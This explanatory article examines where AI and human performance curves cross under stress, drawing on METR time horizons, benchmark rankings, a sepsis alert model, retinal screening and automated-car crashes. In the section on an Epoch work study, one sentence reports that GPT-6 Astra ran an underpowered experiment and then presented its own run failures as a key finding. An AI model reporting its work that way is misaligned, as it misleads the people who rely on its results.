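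Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives a bounded interval can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level allows. This includes the standard bootstrap, although it works well for the slope difference itself. A modified bootstrap avoids the problem by resampling the test statistic behind Fieller's formula instead of the ratio. Simpler approximations are also fine when the slope difference is well away from zero. Reporting a crossover only when its interval is bounded does not solve the problem, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds for the reported cases.

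Locating a crossover point precisely takes a lot of data. *Confidence intervals for distinguishing ordinal and disordinal interactions in multiple regression* (2015) compared several methods in simulations and found that adequate precision took samples of more than 500. Those simulations used ordinary regression, so the number is only a rough guide for AI tests. Still, *ReliabilityBench* had 20 tasks and *AgentPerturb* had 25 per benchmark, far fewer than 500.

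### Where is one curve reliably ahead?

A buyer usually needs to know only which system is better under their own conditions, rather than the exact crossing point. The *Johnson–Neyman technique* can show this directly. *On the Johnson-Neyman Technique and Some Extensions Thereof* (Potthoff, 1963) describes it as finding the region in which a test would reject the hypothesis that two groups have the same expected score. For two degradation curves, the analyst calculates the gap between them and its error bar at each stress level, then marks where A is reliably ahead, where B is, and where neither is.

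With 100 items per level, A is reliably ahead below 1.5 and B above 3.2. These are the same numbers as in Fieller's interval, because both methods test whether the gap at x could be zero. The strange interval for 20 items now makes more sense. B is reliably ahead between 4.8 and 37, but the tests stop at 5, so only the sliver from 4.8 to 5 has any data behind it. With 10 items, neither system is reliably ahead anywhere. (Each stress level carries its own 5% risk of error, so the risk of a mistake somewhere in the range is higher than 5%.)

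The tested range matters just as much when the calculation gives a precise answer. *Moderation analysis in two-instance repeated measures designs* gives an example in which the effect of a pain treatment depends on a patient's inflammation score. The boundaries between significant and non-significant effects are −0.63 and 11.79. But the patients' scores ranged only from −1.73 to 2.14, so the software reports only the boundary at −0.63.

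AI testers should copy that habit, because there are no results beyond an extrapolated crossover to confirm it. The RE-Bench crossover is more certain because it falls between two measured results, with agents ahead at a two-hour time limit and people ahead at eight hours.

### A human-relative time horizon

The 2026 LessWrong forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human participants as an alternative to METR's 50% time horizon. This is a crossover point, with the logarithm of task length as the stress level.

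The author's argument is that 50% is an arbitrary standard for "human level", because people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's human curve implies that people would complete about 3% of month-long tasks, so it would be odd to demand 50% from an AI. (The 3% seems to assume a month of 24-hour days. For METR's month of 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7%.)

The post writes the slopes as negative numbers. Written as positive losses per doubling of task length, its figures are:

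| | α | β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 2.55 | 0.39 | 98 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 0.58 | 137 minutes |

The crossing is at

log₂ t* = (4.1 − 2.55) / (0.58 − 0.39) = 8.16

which is about 286 minutes. The post gives 269 minutes, or four and a half hours, because it uses unrounded inputs. Even rounding matters here: other values that round to the same four numbers could put the crossing anywhere from 3 to 8 hours.

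GPT-5 stays ahead of people on tasks of up to 269 minutes, even though its own 50% horizon is only 137 minutes. People's 50% horizon is shorter still. On a 137-minute task, GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time and people about 45%. At 269 minutes, both succeed about 36% of the time. So the human-relative horizon can be a task length at which both people and AI usually fail.

### 444 billion minutes or 36

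For Claude Opus 4.5, the same formula gives 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. The result is this large because the formula divided by nearly zero, not because the model was vastly better than GPT-5. Its fitted slope was 0.40, almost the same as the human one.

The post gives the human slope as 0.39 in one place and 0.38 in another, presumably because of rounding, but this difference of 0.01 changes the crossover point enormously. Opus 4.5's slope and its 50% horizon of 289 minutes imply an α of about 3.27. The crossover is then at a task length of about 69 billion minutes if the human slope is 0.38, and far longer than the age of the universe if it is 0.39.

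The author then tries a stronger human baseline. On METR's curve, people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks. If they completed 50%, with α unchanged, the human slope would be about 0.26, and the crossover point for Opus 4.5 would drop to 35.9 minutes.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Crossing for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Crossing for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
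| 50% (assumed) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

One assumption about people shortens Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of 12 billion and puts it behind the other model. The success rates behind those crossings, calculated from the same curves, are much less dramatic:

| Task length | Opus 4.5 | People (METR's curve) | People (stronger baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 63% |
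| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 leads METR's curve by 11 to 15 points at all three lengths but trails the stronger baseline by 3 to 17. An employer can act on these gaps, and the figure of 444 billion minutes adds nothing to them.

The author warns readers not to over-interpret that figure, because it is extremely sensitive to estimation error and both success rates would be close to zero on such long tasks (a few in a million, based on the fitted curves). The author concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

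Later revisions show how fragile the other crossings are. Zhao's refit of METR's newer data gives GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 the same slope, 0.55, with 50% horizons of 4.0 and 4.9 hours. GPT-5 would then cross the old human curve at about 40 hours and Opus 4.5 at about 80. These figures are only illustrative, because the human curve comes from the older tasks and fitting method. But GPT-5's 50% horizon less than doubled, while its crossing point increased ninefold, from well inside the tested range to beyond METR's longest task of 30 hours.

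### Objections to the trend

The post also estimates that AI's human-relative horizon was doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, fitted the human-relative trend better than an exponential curve did. The author projected that AI would beat METR's human curve at every task length by September 2026. That date moved to late December 2026 if people were assumed to complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they were assumed to complete 80%.

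The author notes that a stronger baseline delays the date by only a few months, even though it greatly changes the current horizon. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but some of the explosive growth comes from the formula itself. As two slopes converge, their crossing point moves towards infinity, even if the model barely improves on actual tasks. The author also concedes that the statistical case for the hyperbola depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

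A commenter on the post doubted that AI slopes were converging on the human slope. The commenter used the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is larger when the slope is gentler. For OpenAI's models, this ratio rose and fell with no obvious pattern, from 5.54 for GPT-4 to 4.39 for o3 and 5.36 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratio then jumped to 10.64 for Opus 4.5. The author replied that the trend in slopes was statistically significant for OpenAI's models (one-sided p of about 0.04), but agreed that it was noisy and that the trend across all companies had become significant only with Opus 4.5. That cross-company trend is weak evidence of convergence because its significance depends on the newest and most extreme point.

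The commenter also suspected that Opus 4.5's long horizon came from surprisingly poor results on some much shorter tasks. METR's later analysis of Opus 4.6 makes this plausible, since failures on easy tasks flattened that model's curve. And if all AIs share a slope, as METR's most accurate predictions assumed, the near-match between Opus 4.5's slope and the human slope was probably an accident of the fit.

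### How good were the human participants?

METR collected its human data to time successful attempts, not to measure how often people succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other participants. A contractor who got stuck could often earn more by guessing, or by giving up and starting another task. Of roughly 460 attempts on the main group of tasks, 286 produced usable times.

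The contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human 50% horizon of about eight hours. They measured about an hour and a half, which they call artificially low. METR also excludes failed human attempts when it estimates task lengths, because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI.

People are presumably most tempted to give up on long tasks. If so, better incentives would raise the long end of the human curve most and make its slope gentler, the same change that cut Opus 4.5's crossing to 36 minutes. There is little data on long tasks to settle this. METR had measured human times for only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original task set, and it has them for five of 31 in the enlarged set.

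However, pay does not explain every human failure. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and an employer's staff might lack it too. The true human curve is probably above METR's, but nobody knows how far.

### When should a person take over?

A crossover point is most useful to an organisation that can choose whether a person or a machine does each job. A company using VGG-16, which fell behind people at a noise width of about 0.03 in the 2017 tests, could have let it sort the cleaner pictures and sent the noisier ones to people. The 2025 tests on a wider range of noise would suggest the opposite rule for the three best models, with the machine taking only the noisiest pictures, because people were ahead until the noise was very heavy.

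The exact crossover point may not matter much, because the two curves are close together near it. Suppose that A is a machine and B is a person, and the tester knows only that their curves cross somewhere between 1.5 and 3.2. Anywhere in that range, the worse of the two is at most about 6 percentage points behind the better one.

Cost can move the changeover further than statistical error does. If a failure costs $100 and using the person costs an extra $10 per job, the person is worth using only when they are at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. With these curves, that happens at about x = 3.5, past the crossing at 2.5.

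A company also has to know how hard a job is before assigning it. Noise in a picture is easy to measure in advance, but the difficulty of an ordinary photograph is not. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues used the machine's own confidence as a measure of difficulty. They compared 13 image classifiers with human labels for 10,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Every classifier was more accurate overall, scoring 84.5% to 90%, compared with about 82% for each set of human labels.

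When Liu and colleagues sorted the pictures by the machine's confidence, the human and machine accuracy curves crossed. Machine accuracy fell steeply as confidence dropped, while human accuracy barely changed, so people were more accurate on the pictures where the machine's confidence was lowest. A straight-line fit gave slopes of 1.00 for the machines and 0.11 for people.

The researchers then gave a picture to a person whenever the machine's confidence fell below a threshold. This raised accuracy even though the people were worse overall, and it helped more than giving the picture to another machine. A threshold of 0.6 was about as good as any for one group of classifiers, but it was significantly worse than the best threshold for classifiers that combine several networks. A company would therefore need to find the best threshold for its own system.

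People were useful partners for a classifier because they made different mistakes. One classifier was 85.0% accurate. A referee who always picked the right answer when either partner had it would reach 95.8% by pairing that classifier with an 81.9% accurate person, but only 92.3% by pairing it with a 90.0% accurate machine. The person and the classifier were both wrong on 4.2% of pictures, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. The two machines were both wrong on 7.7%, compared with an expected 1.5%.

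These classifiers had learned from error-filled human labels. Liu and colleagues note that the best models trained on clean labels are extremely accurate on these photographs, which would leave a person much less to correct. The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because human and machine accuracy declined together when the researchers sorted the pictures by how long people took to label them or by how much people disagreed. If a company used either measure to decide which pictures its machine should pass to people, people would struggle with those pictures too.

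## Do crossover points predict failures in use better than leaderboard ranks?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether crossover points predict failures in use better than leaderboard ranks. A direct test would need many AI systems, a degradation curve for each one measured before its release, and a record of how often each then failed at real work. Researchers could then compare how well leaderboard rank, degradation slope, crossover points, and success at the expected stress level had predicted those failures.

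Two recent papers come closest to answering this question, but both study scores rather than degradation curves. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) examines whether rankings of AI agents on public tests hold on private tests, not whether they hold in actual use. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares models' scores on common-sense benchmarks with their usefulness in later tasks, a relationship it describes as relatively unmapped. Arithmetic can settle part of the question, and the rest depends on indirect evidence.

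### Why a crossover is not enough

A system's expected success rate is its degradation curve averaged over the conditions it meets:

expected success = w₁p(x₁) + w₂p(x₂) + …

Here w is the share of cases at each stress level, and p is the success rate at that level. The table applies this to the invented systems A and B, whose curves cross at x = 2.5.

| Share of cases at x = 0, 2 and 4 | A succeeds | B succeeds |
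|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 87% | 83% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 71% | 73% |

The crossover point is the same in both rows, but A is the better choice in the first and B in the second. A buyer who knows only the crossover point can't tell which system will fail more often.

A buyer who also knows the average stress level can still choose the wrong system. In the second row the average is 2.2, below the crossing. At x = 2.2, A succeeds 78% of the time and B 75%, so a buyer who planned for the average job would choose A and get more failures. B does better overall because it leads by 15 points at x = 4, while A leads by only 7 points at x = 0 and 3 at x = 2. If all the other jobs are clean (x = 0), B wins once about a third of jobs are at x = 4. If the others are at x = 2, about 18% is enough.

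A crossover point also describes only a pair of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and listing their crossings doesn't rank the systems. A buyer who can average each system's curve over the expected conditions can rank them that way and no longer needs the crossings. Crossings are more useful earlier, for checking whether the leaderboard is good enough. If no two curves cross within the range of conditions the buyer expects, the leaderboard order is right for every mix of those conditions.

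A buyer could instead run both systems on a random sample of their own jobs, which would cost less than measuring a curve and would automatically include the right mix of conditions. But with 200 jobs for each system, the difference between two success rates near 72% has a margin of error of about ±9 points. The sample would also provide little information about conditions that are rare now but might become common later, where a curve should help most.

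People tend to give an agent longer jobs once it handles short ones well, so a better agent may end up with the same failure rate as a worse one. Failure records from two companies are therefore hard to compare unless both recorded how difficult the jobs were.

### Equal scores, different failures

Two models can tie on a benchmark and behave very differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace many such cases to *underspecification*. Many different networks can score about equally well on test data that resemble their training data, just as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. The network that training produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it started from.

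With underspecification, networks trained in the same way learn different patterns, so some hold up under stress and others don't. In a more familiar problem, the training data lead every network to learn the same misleading pattern. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer came to rely heavily on the ink. Other networks trained on the same pictures would probably do so too. They would all get worse on pictures without ink, and their ranking might stay the same.

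D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In each field, they trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, checked that their ordinary scores matched, and found that their stress test results differed. On the degradation curve, this means networks with the same α can have different values of β. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to measure its curve again, even if the benchmark score hasn't changed.

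The stress tests show that a leaderboard can miss real differences between networks, but not that a degradation curve would predict failures in use. The tests did not measure failures in use, and a curve for blur would not help if two networks differed only in how they handled a new camera.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

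That two-point lead did not appear in the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested the models' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and four other models. None of the six met the staff standard, including the two at the top of the index.

This is only one organisation's work, and the October average covered five categories of task, so the tie between the two leaders could be a coincidence. Also, if failure means falling short of the staff standard, all six models in the later test failed, which leaves no order to predict from an index or a curve.

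If partly correct work counts, it is still unclear whether a degradation curve would have done better than the index. In October, the models did well on clearly defined tasks and worse on open-ended ones, so open-endedness might work as a stress scale if someone could find a way to measure how open-ended a task is. But it is hard to think of a standard stress test that would have predicted some of the more particular errors. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

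A leaderboard rank depends on the mix of subjects as well as the mix of stress levels. Lee reports that on software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 work tasks in fields from chip design to law, but was poor at software engineering. A software company could choose better by using the score for its own field instead of the overall rank, without a degradation curve.

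### How often do ranks carry over?

Some rankings carry over well to new tests. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between models' results on two widely used benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro. But for agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 among six very different benchmarks.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models picked at random will come in the same order on both benchmarks about 91% of the time when the correlation is 0.96, 83% when it is 0.85, and 61% when it is 0.32. Chance alone would give 50%. Models with similar scores will switch order more often than a random pair, as with accuracy on the line in image recognition.

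A ranking can also hold up when scores fall sharply. In a planning contest that *Beyond Static Leaderboards* analyses, teams averaged 11.3 points lower on the private test than on the public one, but the two rankings still correlated. The public leaderboard couldn't separate many of its 20 teams, though, because they shared only eight distinct scores.

Agreement between benchmarks may partly reflect how they are scored. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models, finds that whether two benchmarks use the same AI model as a judge is a better predictor of how similar their results are than whether they test the same concept. A shared judge can't explain the agreement between BBH and MMLU-Pro, since their questions have fixed answers, but the finding is a reason to be careful with benchmarks of safety or writing.

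AI agents have improved at real jobs as their benchmark scores have risen. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives later results of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 19 projects, too many to attribute to chance, while Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only about five.

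METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports similar evidence from people who work with AI. In this pilot experiment, participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A buyer who chose the newer, stronger model would have done well in both studies. Neither study tests the harder choice between two models with nearly equal scores.

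The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study is evidence about the models' quality rather than their ranking, because a leaderboard could rank medical models correctly even if none of them were safe. The report also mentions error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones, which is a more direct problem for rankings.

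*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns that an average score can mask failures among novice users or in untested settings. The average depends on the mix of conditions tested. A tutoring program might score 90% across all students but 60% among beginners, so a school full of beginners would see the lower score.

### Sepsis alerts in four hospital systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations then found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient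 without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had installed the new version (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At each health system, they set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

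| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged visits that did involve sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The new version beat the old one at all four health systems, on every measure and at every alert level, so there was no crossover. Epic's own tests of the new version, which gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were also a reasonable guide to its performance in hospitals.

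But a hospital couldn't work out from a ranking how many false alarms to expect. At Michigan, 87 of every 100 flagged visits did not involve sepsis. The share of false alarms depends partly on the mix of patients. In Oregon, the program flagged 60% of the visits with sepsis and about 12% of the others, and 26% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, only 8% of the flags would be right at a hospital where 1.8% of visits involved sepsis.

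To predict where the program would do worst, a stress curve would need a scale for comparing hospitals, and there is no obvious one. One possible scale is the number of scores per patient, since the AUROC in the table falls as that number rises. The program rescores every patient every 15 minutes, so someone who stays for a week has many more chances to set off a false alarm than someone who goes home after three hours. However, four health systems are far too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, Michigan still had the lowest AUROC, so the number of scores can't be the whole explanation.

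The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, a fault that a stress curve would be unlikely to reveal. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the program could appear to give early warning in a test while telling doctors what they already knew. To check the new version for this fault, Wong and colleagues also measured how well it did before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. On this measure, its AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower.

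They recommend that each hospital test the program on its own patients. For this case, that seems better than relying on a leaderboard or a curve.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

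A clinic also gets photographs that nobody can grade. Suppose an algorithm is right about 95% of gradable photographs, but a fifth of a clinic's photographs are too poor to use. Only 76% of patients then get a correct result. A test that leaves out unusable photographs omits the worst end of the degradation curve, where many of some clinics' photographs could fall.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that social and environmental factors affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an eye specialist, and nurses varied in how well they assessed the photographs. There was therefore no single human curve to compare with the system's. The point at which a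 nurse should take over from the system, or hand over to it, would have differed from clinic to clinic.

The developer could probably have predicted part of the trouble from a stress curve. Photograph quality is easy to grade, so the developer could have darkened and blurred good photographs step by step and recorded how often the system gave a wrong answer or none. The developer could then have used a sample of photographs from each clinic to estimate how many patients would leave without a result. The curve would not have shown how those patients affected a busy clinic's day.

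Later results from live use were good. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The study referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images as well as disease. Referring patients with ungradable images is sensible, but it means that some of the effect of poor conditions is extra work for specialists, which doesn't lower the accuracy figure. Anyone comparing curves with failures in use would have to decide whether an unnecessary referral counts as a failure.

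### Automated cars at dusk

Road crashes look like good evidence because police and companies record them along with the light, the weather and what each car was doing. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at a similar place, on the same day of the week and at a similar time. They then calculated odds ratios for various conditions. A ratio above 1 means that the condition was more common among the automated cars' crashes than among the matched human ones.

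| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Going straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

It is tempting to conclude that automated cars crash five times as often as people at dusk, and the paper's abstract says roughly that. But the study compares crashes with other crashes and has no figures for miles driven in each condition. Suppose that human drivers and automated cars cover the same distance in each kind of light. These invented crash counts give an odds ratio of 5.25 both times:

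| | Daylight | Dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 |
| Automated cars, first case | 12 | 7 |
| Automated cars, second case | 24 | 14 |

In the first case, the automated cars are safer in both kinds of light. In the second, they are safer by day and more dangerous at dusk, so the curves cross. With equal distances, an odds ratio measures how much more steeply one side gets worse, but not the height of either curve, so it can't show whether they cross. If automated cars did more of their driving at dusk, even the difference in slope could be false. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that the two groups' exposure is too unbalanced for a direct comparison.

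The dusk result has another weakness. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of the automated and partly automated cars' crashes and 4.9% of the human drivers' crashes, the opposite of the matched result. The rain result also reversed. Before matching, rain was present in 11% of the automated and partly automated cars' crashes and 5% of the human drivers', but the odds ratio after matching was 0.34. The unmatched figures include cars with driver-assistance features and crashes outside California, so they should differ somewhat from the matched ones, but a complete reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on which crashes the researchers compare. Since they matched on time of day, most matched crashes probably happened in the same light, and the dusk estimate depends on the others.

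If the dusk effect is real, a curve of a car's camera performance against brightness might not have predicted it. Night is darker than dusk, and Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that the trouble comes from changing light, long shadows and reflections. Turning can't be measured as a level of stress either, though the number of other cars and pedestrians at a junction might be.

Other crash studies have similar limits. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) lists both adverse environments and weekdays among the risk factors when automated and human-driven cars share the road. Weekdays aren't a harsh driving condition, but they may bring more traffic. To compare crash curves, researchers would need the miles driven by each kind of car in each condition.

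### How to run a decisive test

None of the field cases or studies has data on both degradation curves and failures in use, but a single trial could collect both. A company that handles thousands of similar jobs a week, such as insurance claims or software repairs, would be a good place to run it.

Before the trial, the researchers would measure every system's degradation curve, sample the company's recent jobs to estimate the mix of conditions, and publish their forecasts. The company would then assign each incoming job to a system at random, much as METR assigned people to models. Otherwise, the systems with the best reputations would probably get the hardest jobs and look worse than they are. If the systems only give advice, several can handle every case at once. In the sepsis study, the old program kept scoring patients in the background after the new one took over.

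Someone would have to rate each job's difficulty before seeing the result, on a scale fixed in advance. Graders who don't know which system did the work would decide whether it failed.

The trial would need many systems and many jobs per system. With ten systems, a correlation of 0.8 between forecasts and failure rates has a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.95, which is too wide to separate a good forecasting method from a mediocre one. With 50 systems, the interval narrows to between 0.67 and 0.88. The company would have to give each system about 7,900 jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 71% and 73%.

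The most informative pairs of systems are those for which leaderboard rank and the averaged curve disagree about which system will fail less. Fifty systems make 1,225 pairs, but the two methods would probably order most of them the same way, and those pairs can't show which method is better. For the rest, the researchers would count how often each method picked the system that went on to fail less. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* uses the term *incremental validity* for a similar idea, whether a score adds information beyond a model's general ability. A curve is worth measuring only if it adds such information.

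The trial should also include a simpler method, a test on a few hundred of the company's own jobs. That test could well predict failures as accurately as the curves do while conditions stay the same. The researchers should therefore keep recording until conditions change, for instance when the company takes on a new kind of customer or its old scanners start to produce blurrier forms. They could then apply the original curves to the new mix of conditions, without retesting any system, and check whether the revised forecasts are more accurate than those from the original test.
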